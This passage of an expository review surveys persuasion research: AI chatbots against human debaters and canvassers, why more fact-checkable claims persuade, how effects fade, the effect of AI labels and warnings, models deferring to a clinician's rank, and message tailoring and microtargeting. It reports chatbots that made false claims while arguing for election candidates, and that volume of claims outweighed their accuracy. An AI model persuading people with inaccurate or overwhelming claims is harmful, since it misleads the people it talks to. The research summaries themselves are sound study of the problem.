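| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
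| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | As above, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The top four persuaders in every group except the ordinary people won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging £8 to £10, based on how they did relative to the AI. They probably did not lose for lack of effort.

AI moved people by about 12.9 points on average and beat human persuaders on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 at the 25th).

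The human groups were fairly close together. Tournament winners did 2.5 points better than ordinary participants, and world-class debaters did only 1.1 points better than the winners. Canvassers who had held thousands of conversations over their careers did no better than the debaters. Greater human skill seems to have brought sharply diminishing returns in this setting. If researchers had tested only humans, they might have concluded that an unknown speaker can't get much beyond nine or ten points in 15 minutes.

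In the first two experiments, even the best of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, because a couple of dozen conversations are too few to judge anyone precisely. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates (the coached debaters have two each) were significantly higher than AI's. Chance would produce about 16 such results even if every human were exactly as good as the AI.

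For the coaching, Hackenburg and colleagues built a tool that let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters' messages were then 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5). They went from 6.0 points behind the AI in the same experiment to 4.1 points behind. The 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses AI's average over several experiments.

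### What more claims can do

The obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was how much they wrote. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

To find out whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI in the second experiment to roughly the speed and message length of a human. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. This version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and had no measurable advantage over the coached debaters, who were the best human persuaders (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

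The restriction lowered persuadees' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 0–100 scale. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only six or seven points, which suggests that the restriction mostly affected the information the AI could provide.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader made in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). In this relationship, each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same number of points, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. Between the two versions of the AI,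 a doubling added about 2.6 points.

After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, humans were only 0.9 points less persuasive than AI, and the confidence interval (−3.0 to 1.1) includes zero. If AI had another important advantage besides making more claims, a larger gap should have remained. The number of claims also predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of words did.

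This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't show that the number of claims explains everything. An R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence when it comes from 13 averages, only four of which are for groups of humans. The restriction also changed the speed and length of the AI's replies, not just the number of claims. And the coached debaters tied with the restricted AI while making far fewer claims. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, compared with the restricted AI's 12. Humans were apparently more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or did something else well.

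In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the other human conversations, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

Telling a model to use information also doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues gave some chatbots this kind of instruction and others a plain request to persuade. GPT-4.1 moved 17.1% of people with the plain request and only 12.7% with the instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with both. The result suggests that the best approach differs between models, although telling a model to use information isn't the same as having it make more claims.

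Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that AI sounds more certain. Claude wrote 70 words per quiz question and the humans wrote 14, but word count did not significantly explain Claude's lead after they controlled for other features of the text. Claude's greater use of words such as "completely" and "definitely" explained part of the lead. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that their AI used fewer such words than the humans did. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where there is often little to argue about, than in a long conversation about policy.

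The experiments can't distinguish between three possible reasons why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little support, as independent facts do under Bayes' rule. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them.

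Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims did (R² = 0.75). Persuadees were also bad at detecting falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt the partner had lied or made things up. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

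A speaker's status should matter most when the listener can't check his claims. In the hospital example, a careful listener barely changed his mind after hearing five such claims from an advocate. The persuadees seem to have given a stranger's claims much more weight. They may not have needed to trust him much, since some claims probably reminded them of things they already partly knew. But the results fit poorly with the idea that people automatically discount what strangers tell them.

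### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations, because changing a rating costs participants nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each persuadee a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, a chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

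Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who donated also gave more.

The friends who texted each other about voting seemed to have an advantage in getting people to act. This experiment shows that a stranger can also get people to act, at least when the action takes a few seconds and costs at most a pound. The canvassers were at a disadvantage because their job normally depends on voice and presence. They also had to find their own approach, while the AI had instructions based on research into what makes people act.

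The number of claims may not explain this result. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The people whom the AI and the canvassers tried to persuade rated the AI higher on all seven methods the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and helping people plan what to do, but the researchers point out that people who feel convinced may rate everything higher.

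Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported the first version of these results in June 2026 in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. In that version, the lead in donations was 10.8 points. Clark concluded that if AI can out-persuade people, those who control it can change society. He wrote this before anyone knew how long the effects lasted.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the persuadees again, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments rated the policies once more. For most of them it had been about ten months. The table gives the persuasive effects in the conversations they followed up, in points:

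| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of AI's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

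Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattentive answers, or participants telling researchers what they want to hear, can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but a weaker one about the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those 11 might have been politeness after a long conversation, though participants who talked to human persuaders had the same reason to be polite.

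AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans', though the two-route theories gave some reason to expect it would. They suggest that attitudes fade faster when people haven't thought much about the arguments, and someone who receives 294 words at once has little time to think of objections. A single follow-up can't show whether most of the loss came in the first week or gradually over the year.

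A single conversation with a stranger, human or AI, therefore seems to have little effect after most of a year. People who see each other every day can repeat their arguments, and so can a chatbot that someone consults every day. None of the experiments tested what happens when the same AI repeatedly argues for the same view.

### What the winners and losers were missing

Most of the human persuaders had no special standing, and those who had some may not have been able to use it. Hackenburg and colleagues don't say in the main text of their paper whether a debater could tell his partner that he had been a world champion. If he could, an unverified claim of expertise wasn't enough to overcome the AI's lead. Otherwise, the experiment compared his skill with the AI's without testing the effect of his prestige. In both cases, he was a stranger in a chat window whose identity his partner couldn't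 confirm.

The trials therefore show that a speaker doesn't need high standing to be more persuasive than skilled strangers. They also rule out any version of the strong claim in which an unknown speaker can't be more persuasive than the best unknown humans, since AI beat them by at least four points. But the results are consistent with a version that sets the limit at, say, 20 points for a stranger and 40 for a trusted friend.

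These trials also leave open whether AI would beat a person whom the audience knew and trusted. In the laboratory experiments, a credible source had an advantage of roughly six to eight points among people who already had an attitude. The coached debaters were only 4.1 points behind the AI, so they would have drawn level if being known and trusted had given them two-thirds of the credible source's advantage. The benefit might be smaller, because much of the laboratory gap may reflect how badly distrusted sources do, and people don't distrust an anonymous stranger as much.

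To settle this, an experimenter could have people talk to a doctor, politician or friend they already trusted, and compare the results with an AI's results on the same people. In some of the conversations, the trusted person could send the AI's messages. That would show how much standing adds when the words stay the same, and whether better words still help someone who already has standing.

Other features of the trials probably helped the AI. The conversations were in text, where the AI could use its speed and the humans could not use their voices or faces. The persuadees were paid volunteers who had agreed to a 15-minute conversation, and many took part several times. The AI's lead held in their first session and in 45 of 49 subgroups, but people who would never sign up may respond differently. Their answers also had little consequence for them, and people might resist harder if they were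 choosing a medical treatment or a pension. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

The persuadees did not know for certain whether they were talking to an AI, but many could probably guess, because no person can type 294 words in less than a second. They rated the AI as 7.5 points more human when it wrote shorter messages at a human pace. If most of them suspected that the faster version was an AI, the suspicion didn't eliminate its lead, but it may have reduced the lead, or increased it if people expect an AI to be well informed.

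## What changes when people think they are talking to an AI

In the trials against human persuaders, the AI and the humans wrote different things, so it is hard to tell how much people's guesses about who they were talking to mattered. Researchers can isolate the effect of that belief by giving everyone text from the same AI and telling some people that a person wrote it. If people rank an AI below a human stranger, the AI label should make the text less persuasive. Two fairly large experiments found no clear difference, a third found that the label made the text much less persuasive, and a further set found that it made the text more persuasive.

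### The same words with a different author

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write one message for each of four policies that few Americans have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of the 1,601 participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't mention an author to the rest. About 95% of those given the AI label believed it, as did 89% of those given the human label.

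Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. The rise was 1.0 point larger with the human label than with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.9). It was almost the same with the AI label as with no label. The AI label could have reduced the rise by a point or two without the experiment detecting it, but a five-point reduction would probably have shown up. Older people, however, reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human label.

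These figures also imply that naming a human policy expert as the author added only about 1.2 points to a message's effect, compared with naming no author. That is far less than the gap of up to 19 points between credible and less credible sources in the laboratory, probably because these participants had no particular reason to distrust an unnamed author.

Gallegos and colleagues called their AI an expert, so a label that just says "AI" might make messages less persuasive. They also used short messages that participants couldn't reply to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested conversations instead. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that experts reject, and then exchanged messages with GPT-4o, which argued against it using facts and evidence. The researchers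 told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert".

Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, and the label made no significant difference to either drop. An expert need not be human, but 45% of the people told they were talking to an expert later described their partner in terms that implied a person. Another 21% suspected an AI, and leaving them out did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, and that a human expert who could produce the same facts as quickly should be just as persuasive. But they also mention a working paper by Goel and colleagues, in which AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when people thought a human expert had written them.

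Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the chatbot to be more persuasive when people were told it was an AI, because they might feel less judged by a machine and less need to save face. They recruited British and American participants with negative views of the Covid vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with each of them against a conspiracy theory they believed. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

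Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with the human label. It rose by 0.8 points in a control group that chatted about the fire service. The drop was 5.9 points larger with the human label than with the AI label (confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Part of that lead probably comes from whom Ballot and colleagues counted. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and kept about 180 who did not, but made no matching exclusion in the AI group. If the 87 had moved by 7 points, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would cut the lead to about four points. If they hadn't moved at all, the lead would be less than two points. The partners labelled human also came with a backstory, and Claude wrote in a casual, less polite style under both labels,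 which people may have found odd in an AI.

Even so, some penalty for the AI seems likely, at least on this subject. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health matters, and that they may have become warier in general since the earlier experiments. But status doesn't seem to explain the penalty. A student and a trainee have little rank and no medical expertise, and it made no difference which of the three people participants thought they were talking to. The human label seems to have helped mostly because participants thought the supposed human was less biased than the AI.

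### Whether people bother to argue

The result most favourable to AI comes from experiments by the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and his co-author Jung, described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026). Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued for the opposite of their view. The researchers told them either that it was an AI or that it was another participant. People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more and argued back less. They openly disagreed less often, used words such as "but" and "however" less, and gave fewer reasons for their own view.

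Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with an AI, which makes them easier to persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was hard-coded. Part of the appeal of arguing is the chance to change someone's mind, and an AI seems to offer little chance of that. But arguing also makes people think of reasons for their own position, which strengthens their belief in it, and people who don't argue miss out on this.

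The experiments tested this explanation in three ways. Telling participants that the AI could be persuaded made them argue with it more and reduced its advantage. Asking participants to try to persuade their partner had the same effect. The AI lost its advantage when participants read a one-way message, which fits Gallegos and colleagues' finding that the label hardly mattered for short messages. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation between arguing and resisting, because the researchers changed people's reasons for arguing and persuasion changed too.

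The other conversation experiments fit less well. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between their two groups in the use of words that connect an argument, or in how much people changed their minds. Ballot and colleagues asked people whether they had looked for flaws in what their partner wrote. The answers did not differ clearly between the labels, and if anything people reported looking harder for flaws when they thought their partner was an AI.

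These experiments may disagree partly because people were arguing about different topics. Few people care much about when others exercise, so a small change in how appealing it is to argue could decide whether they do. Someone who thinks the authorities lied about a vaccine may defend that view against anyone. The supposed human was also different in each case. In Tomaino's experiment it was another participant, whose opinion deserves no special respect, while in Boissin and colleagues' it was an expert, with whom people might argue less anyway. An AI might therefore have an advantage over a stranger of equal status but not over a recognised expert.

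People are sometimes right to think that an AI won't change its position. MIT Sloan reports a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a language model's answer to a business problem. The harder they challenged the answer, the harder the model defended it. Tomaino's explanation implies that if models became easier to persuade and people noticed, users would argue more and the models would become less persuasive.

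### Liking the author and accepting the argument

Many studies find that people like a text less when they think an AI wrote it. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an experiment by Karinshak and colleagues with pro-vaccination messages. When people didn't know the source, they rated AI-written messages as better and more persuasive than real ones from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. When they knew the source, they preferred the agency's messages and said they trusted the AI's less.

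Those are ratings of a message rather than changes in belief, and Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of political messages poorly predict how much the messages persuade. A reader can dislike an author and still have no answer to the author's facts. The dislike could also exist alongside Tomaino's effect, since someone who distrusts an AI may also think it isn't worth arguing with.

People don't always see an AI author as worse, either. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) found that people were more open to views they disagreed with when those views came from an AI, which seemed less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human did. The AI would then be like the stranger in the testimony example who has no reason to make things up. Ballot and colleagues found instead that the AI seemed more biased than the human. Whether an AI looks neutral evidently depends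 on the topic and the audience, and perhaps on the year.

Debates in which people had to guess whether their opponent was a person or an AI offer weaker evidence. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people recognised an AI opponent about three times out of four. Those who believed they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view, although the confidence interval ran from 3% to 83%. Being persuaded could also have caused the belief, because people who have just lost an argument may prefer to think they lost it to a machine.

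Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, told 200 Hebrew speakers in advance whether their partner would be a person or a bot. Participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions, then changed 19% of their answers after chatting with a bot and 24% after chatting with a person. With 50 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. The bot and the person also wrote different things, so any effect of knowing the partner was a bot could have been offset by the bot's better or worse arguments.

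### Voters who knew it was an AI

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on a subject where people might be expected to resist it, the choice of a national leader. They told participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI, then assigned them a chatbot that argued for a particular candidate. Vanguard reported the results by country:

| Country | Shift among supporters of the other side (0–100 scale) | Share who changed how they would vote |
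|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Almost 4 points | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | Up to 10 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | Up to 10 points | About 1 in 10 |

The American figure is for Donald Trump's supporters who talked to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris. About a third of the effect remained after a month.

These experiments show that people can change their minds about something they care about even when they know they are talking to an AI. The shifts were larger than the one point or so that a campaign advertisement achieved in 2016, although a conversation lasts longer than an advertisement and the experiments covered different elections. Because nobody thought the chatbot was human, the experiments can't show how much the AI label reduced its persuasiveness.

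The smaller American effect may have more to do with settled opinions of Trump than with attitudes towards AI. Chatbots that weren't allowed to use facts were much less persuasive, which suggests that the chatbots persuaded people more through their arguments than through any authority people gave them. The chatbots' factual claims weren't always true, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautions that voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes.

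### Trust in AI as an adviser

If an AI has gained its own status, attacking its reputation should make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control brings the benefits its supporters claim or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation.

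Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had been trained on data skewed towards the other party's sources. Others got a stronger version, which added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. A third group got no warning. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the milder warning and 0.86 with the stronger one. The stronger warning cut the conversation's effect by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%).

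The true reduction may be somewhat larger. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a mistaken belief, and such people tend to give slightly less extreme answers the second time anyway. If this drift accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in agreement, the conversation lowered agreement by 1.0 point without a warning, and the stronger warning reduced that effect by 34%. The size of the drift is unknown because the study had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation.

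The stronger warning made a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. In the laboratory experiments on human sources, credible speakers had an advantage of 0.24 to 0.33 standard deviations over less credible ones among people who already had an attitude. An AI's reputation therefore seems to matter about as much as a person's, which supports the weak claim. But these results show no sign of a ceiling, because 34% of the people who had strongly held a mistaken belief reversed their view completely without a warning, and 22% still did so after the stronger one.

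Participants who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more. This fits Tomaino's view that arguing helps people resist persuasion, but it doesn't fit well with his explanation of why they argue. An AI that learned from biased data should seem even less open to persuasion than an ordinary one, so by his account people should have argued with it less. Apparently people will argue with an AI they can't persuade if they think it is on the other side.

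The warnings also lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots, though by only 0.10 standard deviations. Warned participants were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again and less keen on politicians using AI to research policy. Chatbots' reputation is not very secure if a few sentences can damage it. However, people already had some trust in chatbots before the warnings, and unwarned participants were willing to take economic corrections from one.

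Trust in AI also varies widely between people. Ballot and colleagues asked participants in the AI group whether, for example, they trusted AI more than humans when discussing their beliefs. Those who agreed more strongly had changed their minds more (correlation of 0.33). But the researchers asked afterwards, so people may have come to trust the AI because it convinced them, or rated it lower because it had argued against something they believed.

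An adviser with real standing can get people to reconsider by telling them they are wrong. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether an AI can do this with personal dilemmas. They asked 482 American adults what they would do in a situation with no clearly right answer, such as deciding whether to forgive a partner who cheated. An AI then either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it.

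People became more confident in their choice when the AI agreed, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. After a disagreement, they also saw the AI as more machine-like and were less interested in consulting one about such matters again. This looks more like a preference for hearing that one is right than like deference. But the study had no human adviser for comparison, and people may well treat a friend's opinion of their love life the same way. Economic facts are different, because someone else can plainly know more about them than you do. People may already give AI some standing as a source of information, but very little as a judge of how they should live.

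### Language models as listeners

A speaker's rank also influences language models, which matters when researchers test messages on them instead of on people. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 medical questions along with a clinician's answer, and changed only the clinician's title. When GPT-4o disagreed with the clinician, it switched to a medical student's answer in 2.0% of cases and to a specialist's in 12.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 3.5% and 14.4%. Explanations mattered more than rank, since a medical student who gave a valid one got GPT-4o to correct 58% of its wrong answers, while a specialist who gave none got it to correct 36%. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs such as a school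 principal and a teacher. In all six models they tested, the higher-ranking character persuaded the other more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. A campaign that tests its messages on simulated voters could therefore misjudge how much a speaker's rank would matter to real voters, and get a different answer from each model.

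## Tailored messages before language models

Health campaigns, advertisers and political parties were tailoring messages long before chatbots could do it for them. Tailoring usually helped a little. The size of the gain depends heavily on what the tailored message is compared with, and some of the largest reported gains come from comparisons with a message that suited the recipient badly.

### What to tailor a message to

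Age, sex and address are the easiest details to tailor messages to, because campaigns can look them up or buy them. Personality, values and motives take more work, since a campaign has to ask about them or infer them. The most specific messages address the reason a person gives for her own view. A woman who avoids cancer screening because she dreads the result needs a different leaflet from one who can't get time off work. *One size does not fit all*, an early case for tailoring health leaflets, argues that general leaflets can't address each reader's particular needs and concerns.

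The psychologist Joyal-Desmarais argued in a dissertation that matching messages to people's motives should work better than matching them to people's demographics. That seems plausible, because demographics are only a rough guide to what people want. Two sixty-year-olds on the same street may take up running for different reasons.

Matching a message to its reader could help because people are more likely to read something that seems relevant to them, and familiar words and examples take less effort to understand. Readers may also trust a writer more if they feel understood. According to *How effective is tailored print communication?*, people read and remembered tailored leaflets more than general ones, and saw them as more relevant or credible. In six of eight comparisons, they also changed their behaviour more.

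Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, mention an experiment in which a computer gave people advice. When the advice matched how dominant they were, people rated its source as more credible and were more likely to change their minds. This matters for speakers of low standing, who might gain some trust just by tailoring what they say.

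### Where the gain comes from

Suppose a campaign has two messages and an audience made up of two equally large groups. Message A moves group 1 by 4 points and group 2 by 2, while message B moves them by 3 and 4. The table shows what the campaign gets from different ways of using them:

| Who gets which message | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone gets B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
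| Each group gets the message that suits it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The campaign guesses each person's group and is right 70% of the time | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.55 |
| Each group gets the message that doesn't suit it | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

With perfect information, tailoring has an average effect half a point larger than sending everyone B. If only 70% of the guesses are right, 30% of group 1 get B and 30% of group 2 get A, and nearly all of the gain disappears. If p is the share of correct guesses, the average effect is 2.5 + 1.5p, so tailoring does worse than message B when fewer than two-thirds of the guesses are right. The campaign would then do better to send everyone B, but it would have to know how bad its guesses were to make that choice.

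The gain also depends on how much people differ in their responses to messages. If B were better for both groups, there would be no reason to tailor. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) notes in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that political scientists consistently find small and uniform effects from political advertisements, which leaves little to gain from targeting.

The measured benefit of tailoring also depends heavily on the comparison message. In this example, perfect tailoring yields 4 points, which is 14% more than giving everyone the better single message, 23% more than choosing a message at random for each person, and 60% more than giving each person the wrong message. A researcher could truthfully report any of these as the benefit of tailoring, but only the first is what a campaign would gain over a good general message.

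### Health advice and people's motives

*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of printed health materials with 58,454 participants. The correlation between getting tailored material and changing behaviour was 0.074, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, a correlation of this size would mean that about 54% of those who got tailored material did so, compared with 46% of the rest.

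That is about 0.15 standard deviations, less than half the average advantage of a credible source in the laboratory (0.35). The comparison is rough, because the laboratory experiments measured attitudes, which are easier to change than habits such as smoking. A few extra people in every hundred may well justify tailoring for a health service that is printing leaflets anyway, but a speaker hoping to make up for low standing would need a larger effect.

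*Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer, Madzelan and three co-authors, 2022) found a larger effect for messages matched to people's motives. For example, an advertisement might promise personal success to people with individualistic values and benefits for the family to people with more collective ones. Across 702 experiments with 206,482 participants, the average correlation was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22). If half of people were persuaded overall, that would correspond to 60% persuaded with matching and 40% without. The effect is about 0.41 standard deviations, or roughly ten points on a 0–100 scale.

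This would put tailoring on a par with a speaker's credibility, but there are two reasons to think that the gain over a good general message is smaller. The first is that studies commonly mix up the benefit of a matched message with the harm of a mismatched one, as Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) point out in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*. In two experiments on American adults, they showed that a mismatched message can reduce persuasion. When a study compares the two, the measured effect of tailoring therefore includes any harm done by the mismatched message, which a decent general message might not do.

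The other reason is publication bias, the selective publication of successful experiments, which probably also inflated Wilson and Sherrell's average for source effects. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues looked for it with funnel plots, which graph each experiment's result against its precision. The plot is usually lopsided if small experiments with disappointing results are missing.

If the true correlation were 0.10 and journals published only significant results in favour of matching, published experiments with 100 participants would show a correlation of about 0.25 on average. Those with 300 participants, close to the average size in this collection, would show about 0.15. Selective publication could therefore have inflated the effect a good deal, but it is much less likely to have created all of it.

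### Personality and Facebook advertisements

Matz and colleagues tested personality matching outside the laboratory, in three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose people by personality, but it did let them choose people by the pages they had liked. The researchers used a database of millions of users' Likes and personality questionnaire scores to link pages to personality traits. Users who liked the television series Stargate, for example, tended to be introverted, and those who liked a page called Making People Laugh tended to be extraverted.

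The first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, showed women advertisements written for either introverts or extraverts. Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy something if the advertisement matched their personality. The second campaign, for a crossword app, used advertisements written for people high or low in openness to experience, meaning how far they prefer novelty to convention. People were 1.31 times as likely to install the app if the advertisement matched their level of openness.

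Sales were very rare, so the 54% increase amounts to about 53 extra purchases for every million women reached. The table gives the results for each audience:

| Advertisement | Introverted or less open audience | Extraverted or more open audience |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, written for introverts | 159 purchases per million | 114 per million |
| Beauty retailer, written for extraverts | 81 per million | 144 per million |
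| Crossword app, written for less open people | 96 installs per 10,000 | 54 per 10,000 |
| Crossword app, written for more open people | 41 per 10,000 | 48 per 10,000 |

The headline figures compare matched advertisements with mismatched ones, which makes tailoring look best. The table also allows a fairer comparison, between matching and showing everyone the same advertisement. If introverts and extraverts were equally common, matching would have brought the retailer about 151 purchases per million women, and showing everyone the introverts' advertisement would have brought about 136. The gain shrinks from 54% to 11%, which is small enough to be chance. For the crossword app, the advertisement for less open people did slightly better even among the more open, so showing it to everyone would have done slightly better than matching.

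In the third campaign, Matz and colleagues compared a tailored advertisement with the one a games company was already using. The audience was fairly introverted, so the new text offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day, while the old one promised intense action. Installations rose from 32 to 37 per 10,000 people reached. This is closer to the comparison an advertiser would care about, but the new text may also have worked better on everyone, introverted or not. Matz and colleagues report further evidence that this doesn't fully explain the increase.

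Sharp and colleagues objected in 2018 that matching had clearly increased clicks in only two of five comparisons, and that the successful advertisements may just have been better written. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018). The second objection looks reasonable, at least for the crossword app, because one advertisement did better with both audiences.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised the more basic problem that nobody had assigned Facebook users to advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees the advertisement, favouring people it predicts will respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same group of introverts can therefore reach different people within it. Some people may also have seen both. A difference in sales could then come from who saw each advertisement rather than from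 how well the words suited them.

Matz and colleagues conceded in *Reply to Eckles et al* that such software can threaten field studies in general, but thought it very unlikely to explain their results. To mimic a matching effect, the software would have had to find better customers for the introverts' advertisement among introverts and for the extraverts' advertisement among extraverts, and then do something similar for a different product. This is a fair reply for the first two campaigns, but it doesn't apply to the third, which had only one audience. There, any tendency of the software to find better customers for the new advertisement would have looked like a success for tailoring.

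Facebook delivered the advertisements unevenly. Among less open people, it showed the matching crossword advertisement to 18,210 people and the other one to only 8,926. That doesn't prove the two groups differed, but without proper randomisation, readers can't rule it out.

Matz and colleagues hoped that Facebook's newer tools for comparing advertisements would settle the question. These tools have the same weakness, according to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025). They can help an advertiser predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings, but they don't show whether an advertisement did better because of its content or because of its audience.

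Showing advertisements directly to participants avoids the delivery problem. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes three experiments that did this, using real British political advertisements from Facebook and 1,767 participants in total. Participants rated advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive than those that didn't, but these ratings don't show whether the advertisements changed their opinions.

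### What investigators found at Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made personality targeting notorious. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how its chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised the company's success in changing people's votes by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, later seized the company's computers and tried to reconstruct what it had done.

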